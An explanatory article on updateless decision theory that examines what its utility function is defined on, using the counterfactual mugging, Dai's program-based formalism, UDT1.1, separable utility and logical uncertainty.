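# What the utility function of updateless decision theory is defined on

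## Utility functions, possible worlds and deciding without updating

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent picks the response that is best by its original preferences over all the worlds it might be in, without first ruling out the worlds that its observations contradict. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. As in most decision theories, the agent has a utility function, which gives each object in some set, called the function's domain, a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that object. Dai sketched one domain, and later writers have proposed several others.

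### Expected utility and its domain

The orthodox rule for choosing under uncertainty is to take the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by how probable each result is. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the choice of whether to spend a year living on a boat. Suppose the boat is as likely to be seaworthy as not. A year on a seaworthy boat has utility 200, a year on an unseaworthy one 20, and a year at home 100 either way. The boat then has an expected utility of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, which beats 100, so one should sail. In general, for an act A that leads to outcome O₁ in state of the world S₁, O₂ in state S₂ and so on,

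EU(A) = p(S₁) · u(O₁) + p(S₂) · u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) · u(Oₘ).

The utilities here must represent more than a ranking. Replacing 200 with 150 would keep the ranking of the three outcomes the same, but the boat would then score 85 and the advice would reverse. Decision theorists use lotteries to fix the distances between utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Only the zero point and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary.

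Each classical theory has its own domain. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) derived a utility function on outcomes from preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. Leonard Savage (1954) replaced lotteries with acts, which he treated as functions from states of the world to outcomes. Richard Jeffrey (1965) dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes and attached desirability to propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things are or could be.

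The choice of domain matters because an agent can only care about differences between elements of its utility function's domain. Suppose a person likes lemonade more on hot days than on cold ones. "I drink lemonade this weekend" then has no single utility, and Savage's theory fails unless one splits it into two outcomes, lemonade in hot weather and lemonade in cold weather. But the theory also requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including an absurd act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. Thoma has a further worry about very fine domains. Decision theorists forbid circular preferences, in which an agent ranks b above a, c above b, and a above c. If the agent may always count the two occurrences of a as different outcomes, the preferences are no longer circular and the prohibition doesn't constrain anyone.

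### Updating, and a case against it

The probabilities in the formula change as an agent learns. The standard rule for changing them is conditionalization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks into steps. The agent sets the probability of every possibility that contradicts the evidence to zero, then multiplies the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Someone who gives three possibilities probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and then learns that the last is false, moves to 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The first possibility is still twice as likely as the second, because both are consistent with the evidence. The agent then maximises expected utility with the new probabilities, so worlds with probability zero no longer affect its choice.

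This is usually what one wants, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) contains a case where it seems to be a handicap. Omega, who is perfectly honest and can predict people's decisions, appears to an agent and says that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. Nesov rules out the obvious other reasons to pay. The deal is unique, so paying earns nothing in later rounds. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it cannot have signed a contract beforehand that would punish a refusal. The coin is deterministic, so there is no sizeable share of parallel branches of reality in which it lands heads and a copy of the agent collects the money.

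| Policy | If tails | If heads | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that updates on seeing tails assigns heads a probability of zero. It then considers only the tails column, where paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Yet before the toss, the same agent with the same preferences about money would have chosen to commit to paying.

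The LessWrong wiki's *Updateless Decision Theory* classes this as dynamic inconsistency because, given the chance to commit early, the agent strictly prefers a different choice from the one it makes in the moment. The charge applies to both leading decision theories. Causal decision theorists rate an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theorists rate it by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. On either view, the agent keeps its $100 once it has seen tails. However, a causal agent would commit to paying only if the offer came before Omega scanned it to make the prediction, because nothing the agent does after the scan can causally affect the prediction. An agent of either kind may also pay after seeing tails if it thinks it might be the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction.

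UDT avoids this by keeping the whole table. The agent compares policies, which are complete mappings from possible inputs to outputs, and rates each by the original probabilities. It then does whatever the best policy prescribes for the input it has received. An updateless agent can still respond differently to heads and tails, but seeing tails does not remove heads from the calculation. Vladimir Slepnev's *Another Attempt to Explain UDT* (2010) puts the attitude informally: "You're all your copies at once." *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that comparing policies is not enough by itself, because an agent that did so after conditioning on tails would still refuse.

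A little algebra shows when updating makes a difference. Suppose the agent has seen x and must choose a response a. Write u(w, a) for the utility of world w if a is the agent's response to x. By the original probabilities, the expected utility of a is

Σ p(w) · u(w, a) over worlds where the agent sees x, plus Σ p(w) · u(w, a) over worlds where it does not.

In ordinary life, what an agent does on seeing x makes no difference in worlds where it never sees x. The sum over those worlds is therefore the same for every response a and drops out of the comparison. The remaining sum, divided by the total probability of seeing x, is the expected utility after updating, and dividing by a positive constant does not change which response is best. This is why *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) remarks that conditioning on observations is usually the best policy. In the mugging,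 the sum over the other worlds does not drop out. The agent never sees tails in the heads world, but its payoff there depends on Omega's prediction of what it would do if it saw tails.

In Soares and Fallenstein's own example, the agent keeps its money. A blackmailer predicts who would give in and threatens those people. Once the threat has arrived, paying may seem cheaper than refusing. An agent that chooses its policy in advance decides to refuse, so the blackmailer has no reason to threaten it.

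One reader of Nesov's post, unpersuaded by the expected gain of $4,950, imagined another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. With Nesov's sums, the policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. The example doesn't refute updateless choice, but the answer depends on how much weight the agent initially gave to worlds it may never see, and it never revises that weight.

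Another objection is that an agent might not care what happens in a world it knows to be unreal, and no arithmetic proves such indifference irrational. Defenders of UDT can reply that a programmer who wanted money and wrote the agent's code before the toss would write it to pay. This is a good argument about which agents to build, but it is weaker against someone who already exists, has seen the coin, and cares only about the actual world. Much of the dispute is therefore about what the agent's preferences cover, and an updateless agent's utility function has to cover worlds that the agent has strong reason to think it is not in.

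### Logical uncertainty

The algebra relied on the assumption that the agent knows u(w, a), that is, how each world turns out under each response. The agent may not know this even with a full description of w.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a computer whose program the observer knows. He may still be unsure of the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss he did not see or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even and he has not worked it out. He has to look at the coin to learn how it landed, but he can settle the question about the digit just by thinking for long enough. This second kind of doubt is logical uncertainty, which concerns statements that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out.

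Standard probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a mathematical truth and follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the theory must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, although a sensible person without a computer would put the chance at about one in ten. Ian Hacking, who took up Savage's puzzle in 1967, observed that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He thought the problem was entirely general. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, but they describe it as impractical and stress that it does not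 make decisions.

An agent that reasons about its own source code can't avoid uncertainty about logical facts the way a gambler can by declining to bet on pi. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that must choose an output, with access to its own code S and a string of bits X containing all its memories and sensory data. Because S is a definite program, its output on X is already a logical fact, as fixed as a digit of pi. The agent doesn't know that fact yet, and its deliberation is the process of finding it out. When it compares the supposition that it outputs Y with the supposition that it outputs Z, at least one of them is logically false, but the agent can't tell which.

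An agent that knew its own action in advance would be worse off because, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, it would give every other action probability zero. The usual formula for the probability of a result B given an action A divides by the probability of A, so for those other actions it gives 0/0. They contrast a character playing a video game, who holds the entire game in his head and only needs to wonder which game he is playing, with one who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that environment and has to reason about herself as one more piece of it.

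The agent could try to avoid the trouble by leaving its own code out of its model of the world. In the mugging, it would then lose the link between its choice and Omega's prediction, which is its only reason to pay.

### What the function takes as input

None of the classical domains obviously suits an updateless agent. The lotteries of von Neumann and Morgenstern have known probabilities, whereas an updateless agent has to form its own, partly by doing mathematics. Savage's agent has no control over the states of the world, but a world that contains an updateless agent's program, or a predictor's model of it, depends on what the agent chooses. Jeffrey's agent has preferences only over propositions it considers possible, but an agent studying its own code must somehow rate outputs that logic rules out.

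When an agent cares about all possible worlds at once, its utility function could take several kinds of object as input, including the full record of what a set of programs does, a sentence of set theory, a single number, a string of bits, an event, or a fact about which computations run. Dai defined utility on the runs of a list of programs, each standing for a world. He described two problems as open, namely how to handle mathematical uncertainty and how to translate a person's real preferences faithfully into preferences about programs. Later proposals replace the runs with something else, in some cases because of those problems.

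## Preferences over the runs of a list of programs

*Towards a New Decision Theory* starts by asking what else changes if the decision algorithm S returns Y instead of Z on input X. Dai answers this for abstract computations before discussing the physical world. Any program that runs S as a subroutine on X will receive Y, and someone who knows the program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of the choice.

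A choice also has logical consequences for programs that don't contain S. If a program contains a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output as S, then by choosing Y, the agent also settles what that subroutine returns. A subroutine's result can also depend partly on the choice, for example if it returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on some inputs but not others. Omega's prediction in the counterfactual mugging depends on the agent's choice in this way.

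An agent with preferences about how certain programs run can therefore satisfy them by choosing its output well, as long as some of the programs depend on that output. To apply this to the physical world, Dai treats a universe as a program that runs S inside it. (He writes "program" for simplicity, but allows for universes that no program could compute.) The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so it needs preferences about all the candidates.

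### The design in exact notation

Dai describes the algorithm in a paragraph of prose with one formula. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote out the same design in full. Using bold letters for sets, a designer has to specify:

- a sequence of programs P = ⟨P₁, P₂, …⟩;
- a set **X** of inputs that the algorithm might receive, and a set **Y** of outputs that it might return;
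- for each program Pᵢ, a set **E**ᵢ of execution histories that Pᵢ might produce, so far as the algorithm or its writers know;
- a utility function U, which gives a real number to every element of **E** = **E**₁ × **E**₂ × …, that is, to every list E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩ with one history for each program;
- a mathematical intuition M, which takes an input X, an output Y and a list E, and returns the probability that the programs would run as in E if the algorithm returned Y on X.

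For each fixed X and Y, the probabilities M(X, Y, E) sum to 1. When the input X arrives, the algorithm computes for every possible output Y the expected utility

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E), summed over all E in **E**,

and returns the output Y* for which this is highest. Dai writes P_Y(E) where McAllister has M(X, Y, E). He leaves open how the agent arrives at these probabilities. He also regards the averaging itself as a placeholder, because nobody has shown that maximising expected utility is the right way to deal with uncertainty about mathematics.

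The domain of U is therefore the set of lists of histories. A single history is in the domain only if the list of programs has one entry. Most of the lists are logically impossible, because a world program has no free inputs and so has exactly one true history. **E**ᵢ contains others only because the agent hasn't worked out which one is true. The agent can compare even outputs that logic rules out, because U already assigns a value to the runs that would go with each of them. This requires the designer to specify how good various impossible runs would be.

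McAllister's sum can also fail when the list of programs is infinite. If infinitely many of the programs have two or more histories, there are uncountably many lists E, and their probabilities can sum to 1 only if M gives all of its probability to countably many of them. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two histories for infinitely many programs, and treats the programs as independent. Every list E then has probability zero, so the sum is 0. The agent would need an integral instead, and a rule for which sets of lists have a probability. The problem doesn't arise when the list of programs is finite and each program has finitely many histories.

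### The counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's program for the mugging takes the result of the coin toss as its argument, which makes two world programs, P("heads") and P("tails"). He swaps the sides of Nesov's coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads and pays out on tails. The agent begins with $100 in both. P("heads") runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". P("tails") runs a subroutine called Omega_Predict, which examines S and predicts what it would return on "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", P("tails") adds $10,000. The utility of a pair of histories is the average of their final balances.

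Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays, and r the probability that Omega predicts payment if S refuses. There are four pairs of final balances.

| Balance in P("heads") | Balance in P("tails") | U | Probability if S pays | Probability if S refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,100 | 5,050 | q | 0 |
| $0 | $100 | 50 | 1 − q | 0 |
| $100 | $10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | r |
| $100 | $100 | 100 | 0 | 1 − r |

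With a perfectly reliable predictor, q is 1 and r is 0, so the expected utility of paying is 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 10,100 = 5,050, and that of refusing is 0.5 · 100 + 0.5 · 100 = 100. In general, the expected utility is 50 + 5,000q for paying and 100 + 5,000r for refusing. Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin", and with his amounts that margin is one percentage point. The agent most prefers the third row, where it keeps its money and Omega wrongly expects it to pay, but this is unlikely with a good predictor because r is close to zero.

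This calculation uses two kinds of probability. The coin's one half is part of U, while q and r are values of M and concern code whose result is already determined by logic. When the agent receives the input "heads", it looks for the places where its output on "heads" makes a difference, including one inside P("tails"). It leaves the coin's probability at one half because U does not take the input as an argument.

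Whether the agent pays depends on its utility function, however. Dai assumes that utility equals the balance in dollars. If it were the logarithm of the balance, ending with $0 would have a utility of minus infinity, and an updateless agent with only $100 would refuse to pay even a perfect predictor.

In his other worked example, the same rule reproduces ordinary learning from evidence. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. A program draws them one by one without replacement, in an order that depends on a number n between 1 and 10! (3,628,800). Before each draw, the program runs S on the list of colours drawn so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. After the draw, the program adds to the score the base-2 logarithm of the probability S gave to the colour drawn. The agent wants the highest average score over all values of n.

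S does best by returning the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is the probability a Bayesian would assign. For example, if the first ball is red, S receives the input "red" before the second draw, and the next ball is red in 4/9 of those worlds. If S returns p on that input, the part of the average that depends on p is proportional to 4/9 · log p + 5/9 · log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 4/9. Worlds in which the first ball was white don't affect this choice of p, because they never run S on the input "red". In Dai's sample run the total is about −7.98. It would be the same for every order, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the base-2 logarithm of 1/252 is about −7.98.

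### Choosing a whole policy

The rule so far picks an output for whichever input the agent has received. In 2010 Dai described a game that the rule handles badly. Omega copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without communicating. If the picks differ, both copies win a prize, and otherwise neither does. The copies have the same program and preferences.

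They would win if copy 1 picked A and copy 2 picked B. But to apply the original rule, copy 1 has to judge what its choice of A implies about S's output on input "2". If its mathematical intuition is that the outputs match, because a single program produces both, then choosing either A or B wins nothing. If its intuition is that the outputs differ, then A and B look equally good, and it has to break the tie. If it uses a fixed rule, such as taking the alphabetically earlier letter, both copies return A and lose.

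Dai's remedy, which he named UDT1.1 (the original became UDT1), is to choose the whole policy at once. In McAllister's notation, there is now a set **I** of mappings f from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might be implementing. The mathematical intuition takes f in place of the separate X and Y, and the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E in **E**.

It finds the mapping f* with the highest value before it considers its actual input, and then returns f*(X). The copying game has four mappings, two of which win. Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same mapping, for instance 1 to A and 2 to B. Each copy then returns the output which that mapping gives for its own input.

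A commenter on Dai's original post had already come close to this idea, proposing that S should consider what its creator, with enough time and computing power, would have written in a giant table of the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for X. Dai had often described UDT's solutions in terms of the best overall function, and had assumed that picking the best output for each input would produce that function.

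The LessWrong wiki presents UDT1 as ordinary conditional expected utility with the observations dropped, and lists this failure to coordinate as the reason for the revision. Whether UDT1 fails is still disputable, because its definition doesn't restrict M. A designer could choose an M on which copy 1 expects copy 2 to return B, and copy 2 expects copy 1 to return A. This agent would win under the original rule, and both of its expectations would be true. But the designer would have to solve the game in advance and write the answer into M. UDT1.1 calculates the answer itself, which seems a good enough reason to prefer it.

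UDT1.1 also has drawbacks. With twenty possible inputs and two possible outputs, UDT1 compares two outputs when an input arrives, whereas UDT1.1 compares 2²⁰ (1,048,576) mappings from inputs to outputs. UDT1.1's success in the copying game also depends on the copies sharing one program and one utility function. Two agents with different programs are not guaranteed to choose the same mapping. The domain of U is the same in both versions.

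### When utility splits into a weight and a value for each world

In the mugging, U is a sum with one term for each world. Dai points out that preferences take this form whenever what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in the others. The utility function is then separable:

U(E) = w₁ · u₁(E₁) + w₂ · u₂(E₂) + …

Here wᵢ is a weight on the program Pᵢ, and uᵢ assigns a utility to the runs of that program alone. If the weights sum to 1, they look like probabilities, and the formula is the standard one for expected utility with programs in place of states. But Dai defines U on whole lists of histories, so the formula describes a special case.

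For example, suppose an agent cares about chocolate in two worlds, P₁ and P₂. If it cares about the total, its preferences are separable and have the same effect as giving each world a probability of one half. If it instead cares about the amount in P₁ multiplied by the amount in P₂, the value of an extra bar in P₁ is proportional to the amount in P₂, so no fixed weight describes how much the agent cares about P₁.

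The two agents also respond differently to logical uncertainty. Suppose each agent thinks a digit of pi that it can't compute is equally likely to be even or odd. One output puts four bars in both worlds if the digit is even and none in either if it is odd. Another puts four bars in P₁ alone if the digit is even and in P₂ alone if it is odd. Under both outputs, each world has a 50% chance of getting four bars. The agent that adds is indifferent, because it expects a total of four either way. The agent that multiplies prefers the first output, because it expects 0.5 · 16 + 0.5 · 0 = 8 from that output and 0 from the second.

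More generally, an agent with a separable U needs from its mathematical intuition only the probabilities of each program's runs taken separately, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Without separability, it needs the joint probabilities of the different programs' runs. Taking logarithms to turn a product into a separable sum would change the agent's choices. When both amounts are positive, this preserves the ranking of definite results but changes the ranking of uncertain ones.

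Separability is closely related to the Independence axiom of decision theory, which Dai explains informally in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Let A and B be things that could happen in one possible world, and C and D things that could happen in another. If you prefer A with C to B with C, you must also prefer A with D to B with D. The axiom allows goods to complement each other within a world. One reader objected that owning a Nintendo is better than owning a PlayStation if you get a Nintendo game, and worse if you get a PlayStation game. Dai replied that the console and the game are in the same world, so the example shows only that you can't add up utilities for the separate parts of a world.

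His own example has three boxes, of which you may choose one. Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss. To exclude later effects, he adds that the universe ends once you have eaten the fruit. Let P₁ be the world where the coin lands heads and P₂ the one where it lands tails, and list the fruit you eat in each as a pair. Choosing a transparent box gives ⟨apple, apple⟩ or ⟨orange, orange⟩, and choosing the opaque box gives ⟨apple, orange⟩ or ⟨orange, apple⟩. An agent whose U is higher when the fruit differs between the worlds can sensibly pay the penny.

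Dai originally claimed that an ordinary expected utility maximiser could never prefer the opaque box, but then found a mistake. Such an agent might like apples better in the heads world and oranges better in the tails world, and so prefer an opaque box with that arrangement. Independence only rules out preferring both arrangements of the opaque box to both transparent boxes. If U is separable, preferring ⟨apple, orange⟩ to ⟨apple, apple⟩ means that oranges are better in P₂, while preferring ⟨orange, apple⟩ to ⟨orange, orange⟩ means that apples are better in P₂, which is a contradiction. If an agent does have both preferences, no set of weights can be interpreted as its beliefs about which world is real.

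It is less clear whether such preferences are reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that people who violate Independence become money pumps, meaning that a trader can make them poorer through a series of exchanges, each of which they accept. Dai answers that this normally requires circular preferences, and that preferences can violate Independence without being circular. The agent that multiplies its chocolate ranks every list by a single number, so its preferences aren't circular. A better objection is that variety between worlds is a strange thing to want, since nobody in the heads world gets to enjoy the orange in the tails world. It's hard to see why the fruit in other worlds should matter to what one eats if only one world is real. But if they are all real, wanting some of each fruit is no odder than wanting different countries to have different cuisines. So the general form of U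 is more plausible for someone who thinks that the other worlds exist.

### Weights as beliefs or as degrees of caring

If U is separable, its weights still need an interpretation. Dai compares four in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). In the mainstream one, only one possible world is real, and the weights express beliefs about which one it is. Dai finds it arbitrary to single out one world. He adds that most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive, and that we know nothing about any process that might have selected the real world.

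Alternatively, all possible worlds are real and the weights express beliefs about which one we are in. But before observing anything, we seem to have no reason to favour one world over another, and infinitely many equal weights cannot sum to 1. Or the weights might measure how real each world is, but then the degrees of reality seem arbitrary.

Dai leans towards the remaining interpretation, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much one cares about each. The choice of which worlds to care about is also arbitrary, but he thinks people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He concedes that he may just have added another hard problem to those already classed as questions about values.

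Dai moves in this direction because the starting weights are supposed to represent total ignorance, yet any particular set of weights contains information. Weights that favour worlds with short programs, for instance, depend on the programming language used to measure the length. According to Dai, the reply that evolution gave us sensible starting beliefs only helps if evolution itself approximates a process of learning from evidence, and the starting point of that process would also have to represent total ignorance.

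There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the question has a single answer. Suppose U is half the amount of chocolate in P₁ plus the full amount in P₂. We could say that the agent thinks the worlds equally likely and enjoys chocolate twice as much in P₂, or that it enjoys chocolate equally in both and thinks P₂ twice as likely. Both descriptions give the same U up to a change of scale, so they imply the same choice in every situation. Dai reports Nesov's more general point that one can represent the same preferences with two probability functions instead of a probability function and a utility function, and then mix the two so that neither is clearly the beliefs or the values.

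The distinction still matters to anyone who wants to correct an agent's beliefs while respecting its values. Dai gives the example of Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones. The AI may revise a person's weights on worlds only if they are beliefs rather than values.

Dai has two tentative ideas about why human preferences divide into beliefs and values as they do. A mind that stores both as probability functions would have to update both when it learns something, so storing values in a separate utility function halves the updating. And if people have similar starting beliefs and differ mainly in their values, someone who trusts you can adopt your conclusions without hearing all your evidence.

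One commenter raised the main objection to the caring interpretation by asking why, if no fact settles which worlds are real, you shouldn't put all the weight on worlds where everything happens to go your way. Dai replied that people don't choose their weights any more than they choose to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter would start putting all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, he already cares about worlds other than the convenient ones. The commenter granted that this was a good point, but he recalled that he had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and it had failed, which he took as evidence that he lives in a particular kind of world.

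Dai's reply shows that the caring interpretation doesn't justify wishful thinking, but the reply doesn't explain why people's weights favour simple, regular worlds. Someone who believes that simple worlds are more likely can at least try to give reasons, while someone who just cares about them more has no further reasons to give. That person must also allow that a gambler who bets on heads at terrible odds may simply care more about worlds in which coins land heads.

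One can go further than Dai and drop the assumption that all the worlds are real. You might read about creatures that would evolve in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a few fixed rules, and hope that they flourish. If you still hope so after learning that nobody will ever run the simulation, you have a preference about a piece of mathematics, whether or not anything physical corresponds to it. If you also care more about worlds with simple rules, you will prepare mostly for simple observations, since those are the cases where your actions matter most to you. You will then act like someone who expects the world to be simple. This is hard to believe as a description of human psychology. Evolution adapted our ancestors to the environment they lived in, and it is unclear why that would have made them care to some degree about every possible world.

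If somebody builds the agent, we can interpret the weights more modestly, as the designer's beliefs at the time of writing the code. The agent can then use the coin's probability of one half as a constant in a calculation, without any view on how likely or how real either world is. Like the programmer's argument for paying Omega, this interpretation doesn't help people who ask whether they themselves should be updateless.

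### Preferences that refer to oneself

The input to U also limits which preferences it can express. U takes a list of histories, each a complete record of what a program does. A history may include many runs of S on various inputs, but nothing in it marks one of them as the agent's own. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that UDT thereby assumes away indexical values, which are preferences that refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about this copy of oneself more than another. People seem to have such values, and he listed what to do about them among several problems he considers mostly wide open.

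Indexical values are unstable. A comment on *The I-Less Eye*, another LessWrong post, describes a case in which someone is about to make a copy of you and then label the two resulting people A and B at random. A gets a button. If A pushes it, A will be tortured. If A doesn't, B will be tortured for longer. Suppose the torture lasts one hour if A pushes and two hours if A doesn't, and that you care only about your own suffering. Before the copying, you have an even chance of becoming A or B, so you expect half an hour of torture if A pushes and an hour if A doesn't. You therefore want A to push. But if you turn out to be A, pushing means an hour of torture for you and refraining means none, so you refrain, even though you would have committed yourself to pushing beforehand if you could.

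An updateless agent has no such conflict. Both people appear in the same history, and if U decreases with total hours of suffering, it is higher for the history with one hour than for the one with two. U could also give A's suffering more weight than B's, but then B would have that preference too.

Repairing the omission by adding the agent's input as an argument of U, so that A and B have different utility functions, would bring back the instability in UDT1 and would not work in UDT1.1. UDT1 would still run, because it already computes a separate expected utility for each input, but A would then refrain from pushing. A UDT1.1 agent evaluates policies before it considers its input, so if each input had its own utility function, there would be no single quantity to maximise.

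In the discussion under Dai's 2023 post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the missing values are no great loss. In her own mathematical theory of agents, an agent may care only about its own observations, but when several copies exist, they all value each other equally. She thinks this is right, because it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about your copies, and failing to do so is irrational. She compared this failure to planning to be patient and then taking the immediate reward when the time comes. That may describe human psychology accurately, she argued, but a rational agent should be able to settle the disagreement among its different selves by a kind of internal negotiation. Dai was not persuaded that her approach was close to solving his list of problems, and still considered most of them wide open.

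Kosoy's argument is strong when the person at some earlier point didn't know which copy they would be. It is the argument for paying Omega, applied to copies instead of coin tosses. It is weaker for someone who was never uncertain in this way. Suppose A learns about B only after the copying, and has always cared about whoever is sitting in this chair. A can agree that a more impartial person would have made a useful commitment, and still see no reason to be tortured now. Appealing to A's original preferences doesn't settle the matter, because those were indexical too.

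The type of U also allows most selfish preferences. Suppose a selfish person becomes an updateless agent today, and let X₀ stand for all their present memories and sensory data. They could define a U that searches each history for places where S receives X₀, and counts only what later happens to the individuals found there. This function refers to nobody as "me", but it protects nearly everything a selfish person wants, including priority over strangers. It can't express a future copy's preference for itself over another copy. Someone designing an agent can reasonably exclude such preferences, since a designer has little use for copies that work against each other. For people who already have them, UDT's only reason to give them up is that they would have been better off without them at an earlier time.

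## What the mathematical intuition has to supply

The utility function U ranks lists of histories, but an agent can use it to choose an output only after the mathematical intuition M has worked out how the world programs would run under each possible output. Dai left M as a black box. McAllister believes that Dai meant M to have full access to the programs' source code, but McAllister's own definition requires only that M have enough information to assign each list a probability.

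### Finding where the choice matters

M has to find every place where a program depends on what the decision algorithm S returns. Direct calls to S are easy to spot, but *Towards a New Decision Theory* also asks the agent to account for differently written subroutines that always return the same output as S. No general method can find all of these, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether their outputs always match. M therefore has to guess. Unless U is separable, M also has to detect when two world programs depend on the same unknown fact, such as a particular digit of pi.

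Partial dependence is harder still. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. Cooperating is worth 0.8 · 2 + 0.2 · 0 = $1.60 on average, and defecting 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 3 = $1.40. If M treats the opponent's choice as independent of the agent's, with some fixed probability p of cooperating, then cooperating seems to be worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The agent also defects if M includes the dependence but puts the chance of matching choices at 70%, because cooperating is better only above 75%.

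M can also find connections that should not affect the choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI system that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the system perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message demanding $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and he predicts that the system will pay, and when there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains this rule. Once it has arrived, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, so the system seems to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. But paying does not prevent a scandal. By the original probabilities, the policy of paying loses 0.996 · 100 + 0.004 · 150 = $100.2 million on average, and the policy of refusing loses 0.004 · 150 = $0.6 million.

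Whether a UDT1 agent refuses depends on how M uses the input X, which here is the message. M is supposed to use X to identify which of S's outputs to vary. If M also uses X as evidence about the scandal, it does the updating that UDT was meant to avoid, and the agent pays. McAllister's definition of UDT1 does not forbid this. In UDT1.1, M takes a policy but not X, so it has no message to update on.

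### Histories that cannot happen

Suppose there is a single world program P, that S returns either 0 or 1 on the input "go", and that P has two lines:

1. Set a to the output of S on "go".
2. Set the score to 3a + d, where d is 1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even.

The utility of a history is its score. Suppose also that S in fact returns 1 and that the digit is even. (If the digit is odd, this example is itself about an impossible history.)

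| a | d | Score | What is false in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Nothing |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The output of S |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | The digit of pi |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | The output of S and the digit of pi |
| 1 | 0 | 7 | The addition in line 2 |

An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives odd and even a probability of one half each. It expects a score of 3.5 if it returns 1 and 0.5 if it returns 0, so it returns 1. To make this comparison, it needs the utilities of the first four histories, although three of them are logically impossible.

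M can't sort the impossible histories by logic alone, because anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Since S in fact returns 1, the statements "if S returns 0, the score is 7" and "if S returns 0, the score is 0" are both true in ordinary logic, but M has to favour the second. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm returns something other than what it returns, and how the failure spreads to other statements. In 2015 they weren't sure that these questions were meaningful.

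McAllister deals with this by limiting the histories to those that a program might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know". Someone who has computed the digit can delete the third and fourth rows, and someone who has also run S can delete the second. Someone who is bad at arithmetic has to keep the last row. The domain of U therefore depends on what somebody has worked out, and two agents with the same values can have different utility functions because one is better at mathematics. The domain also depends on whose knowledge counts. If the writers know that the digit is even and leave out the histories where it is odd, M must spread its probabilities over the remaining histories, so the writers have unintentionally given the algorithm the answer.

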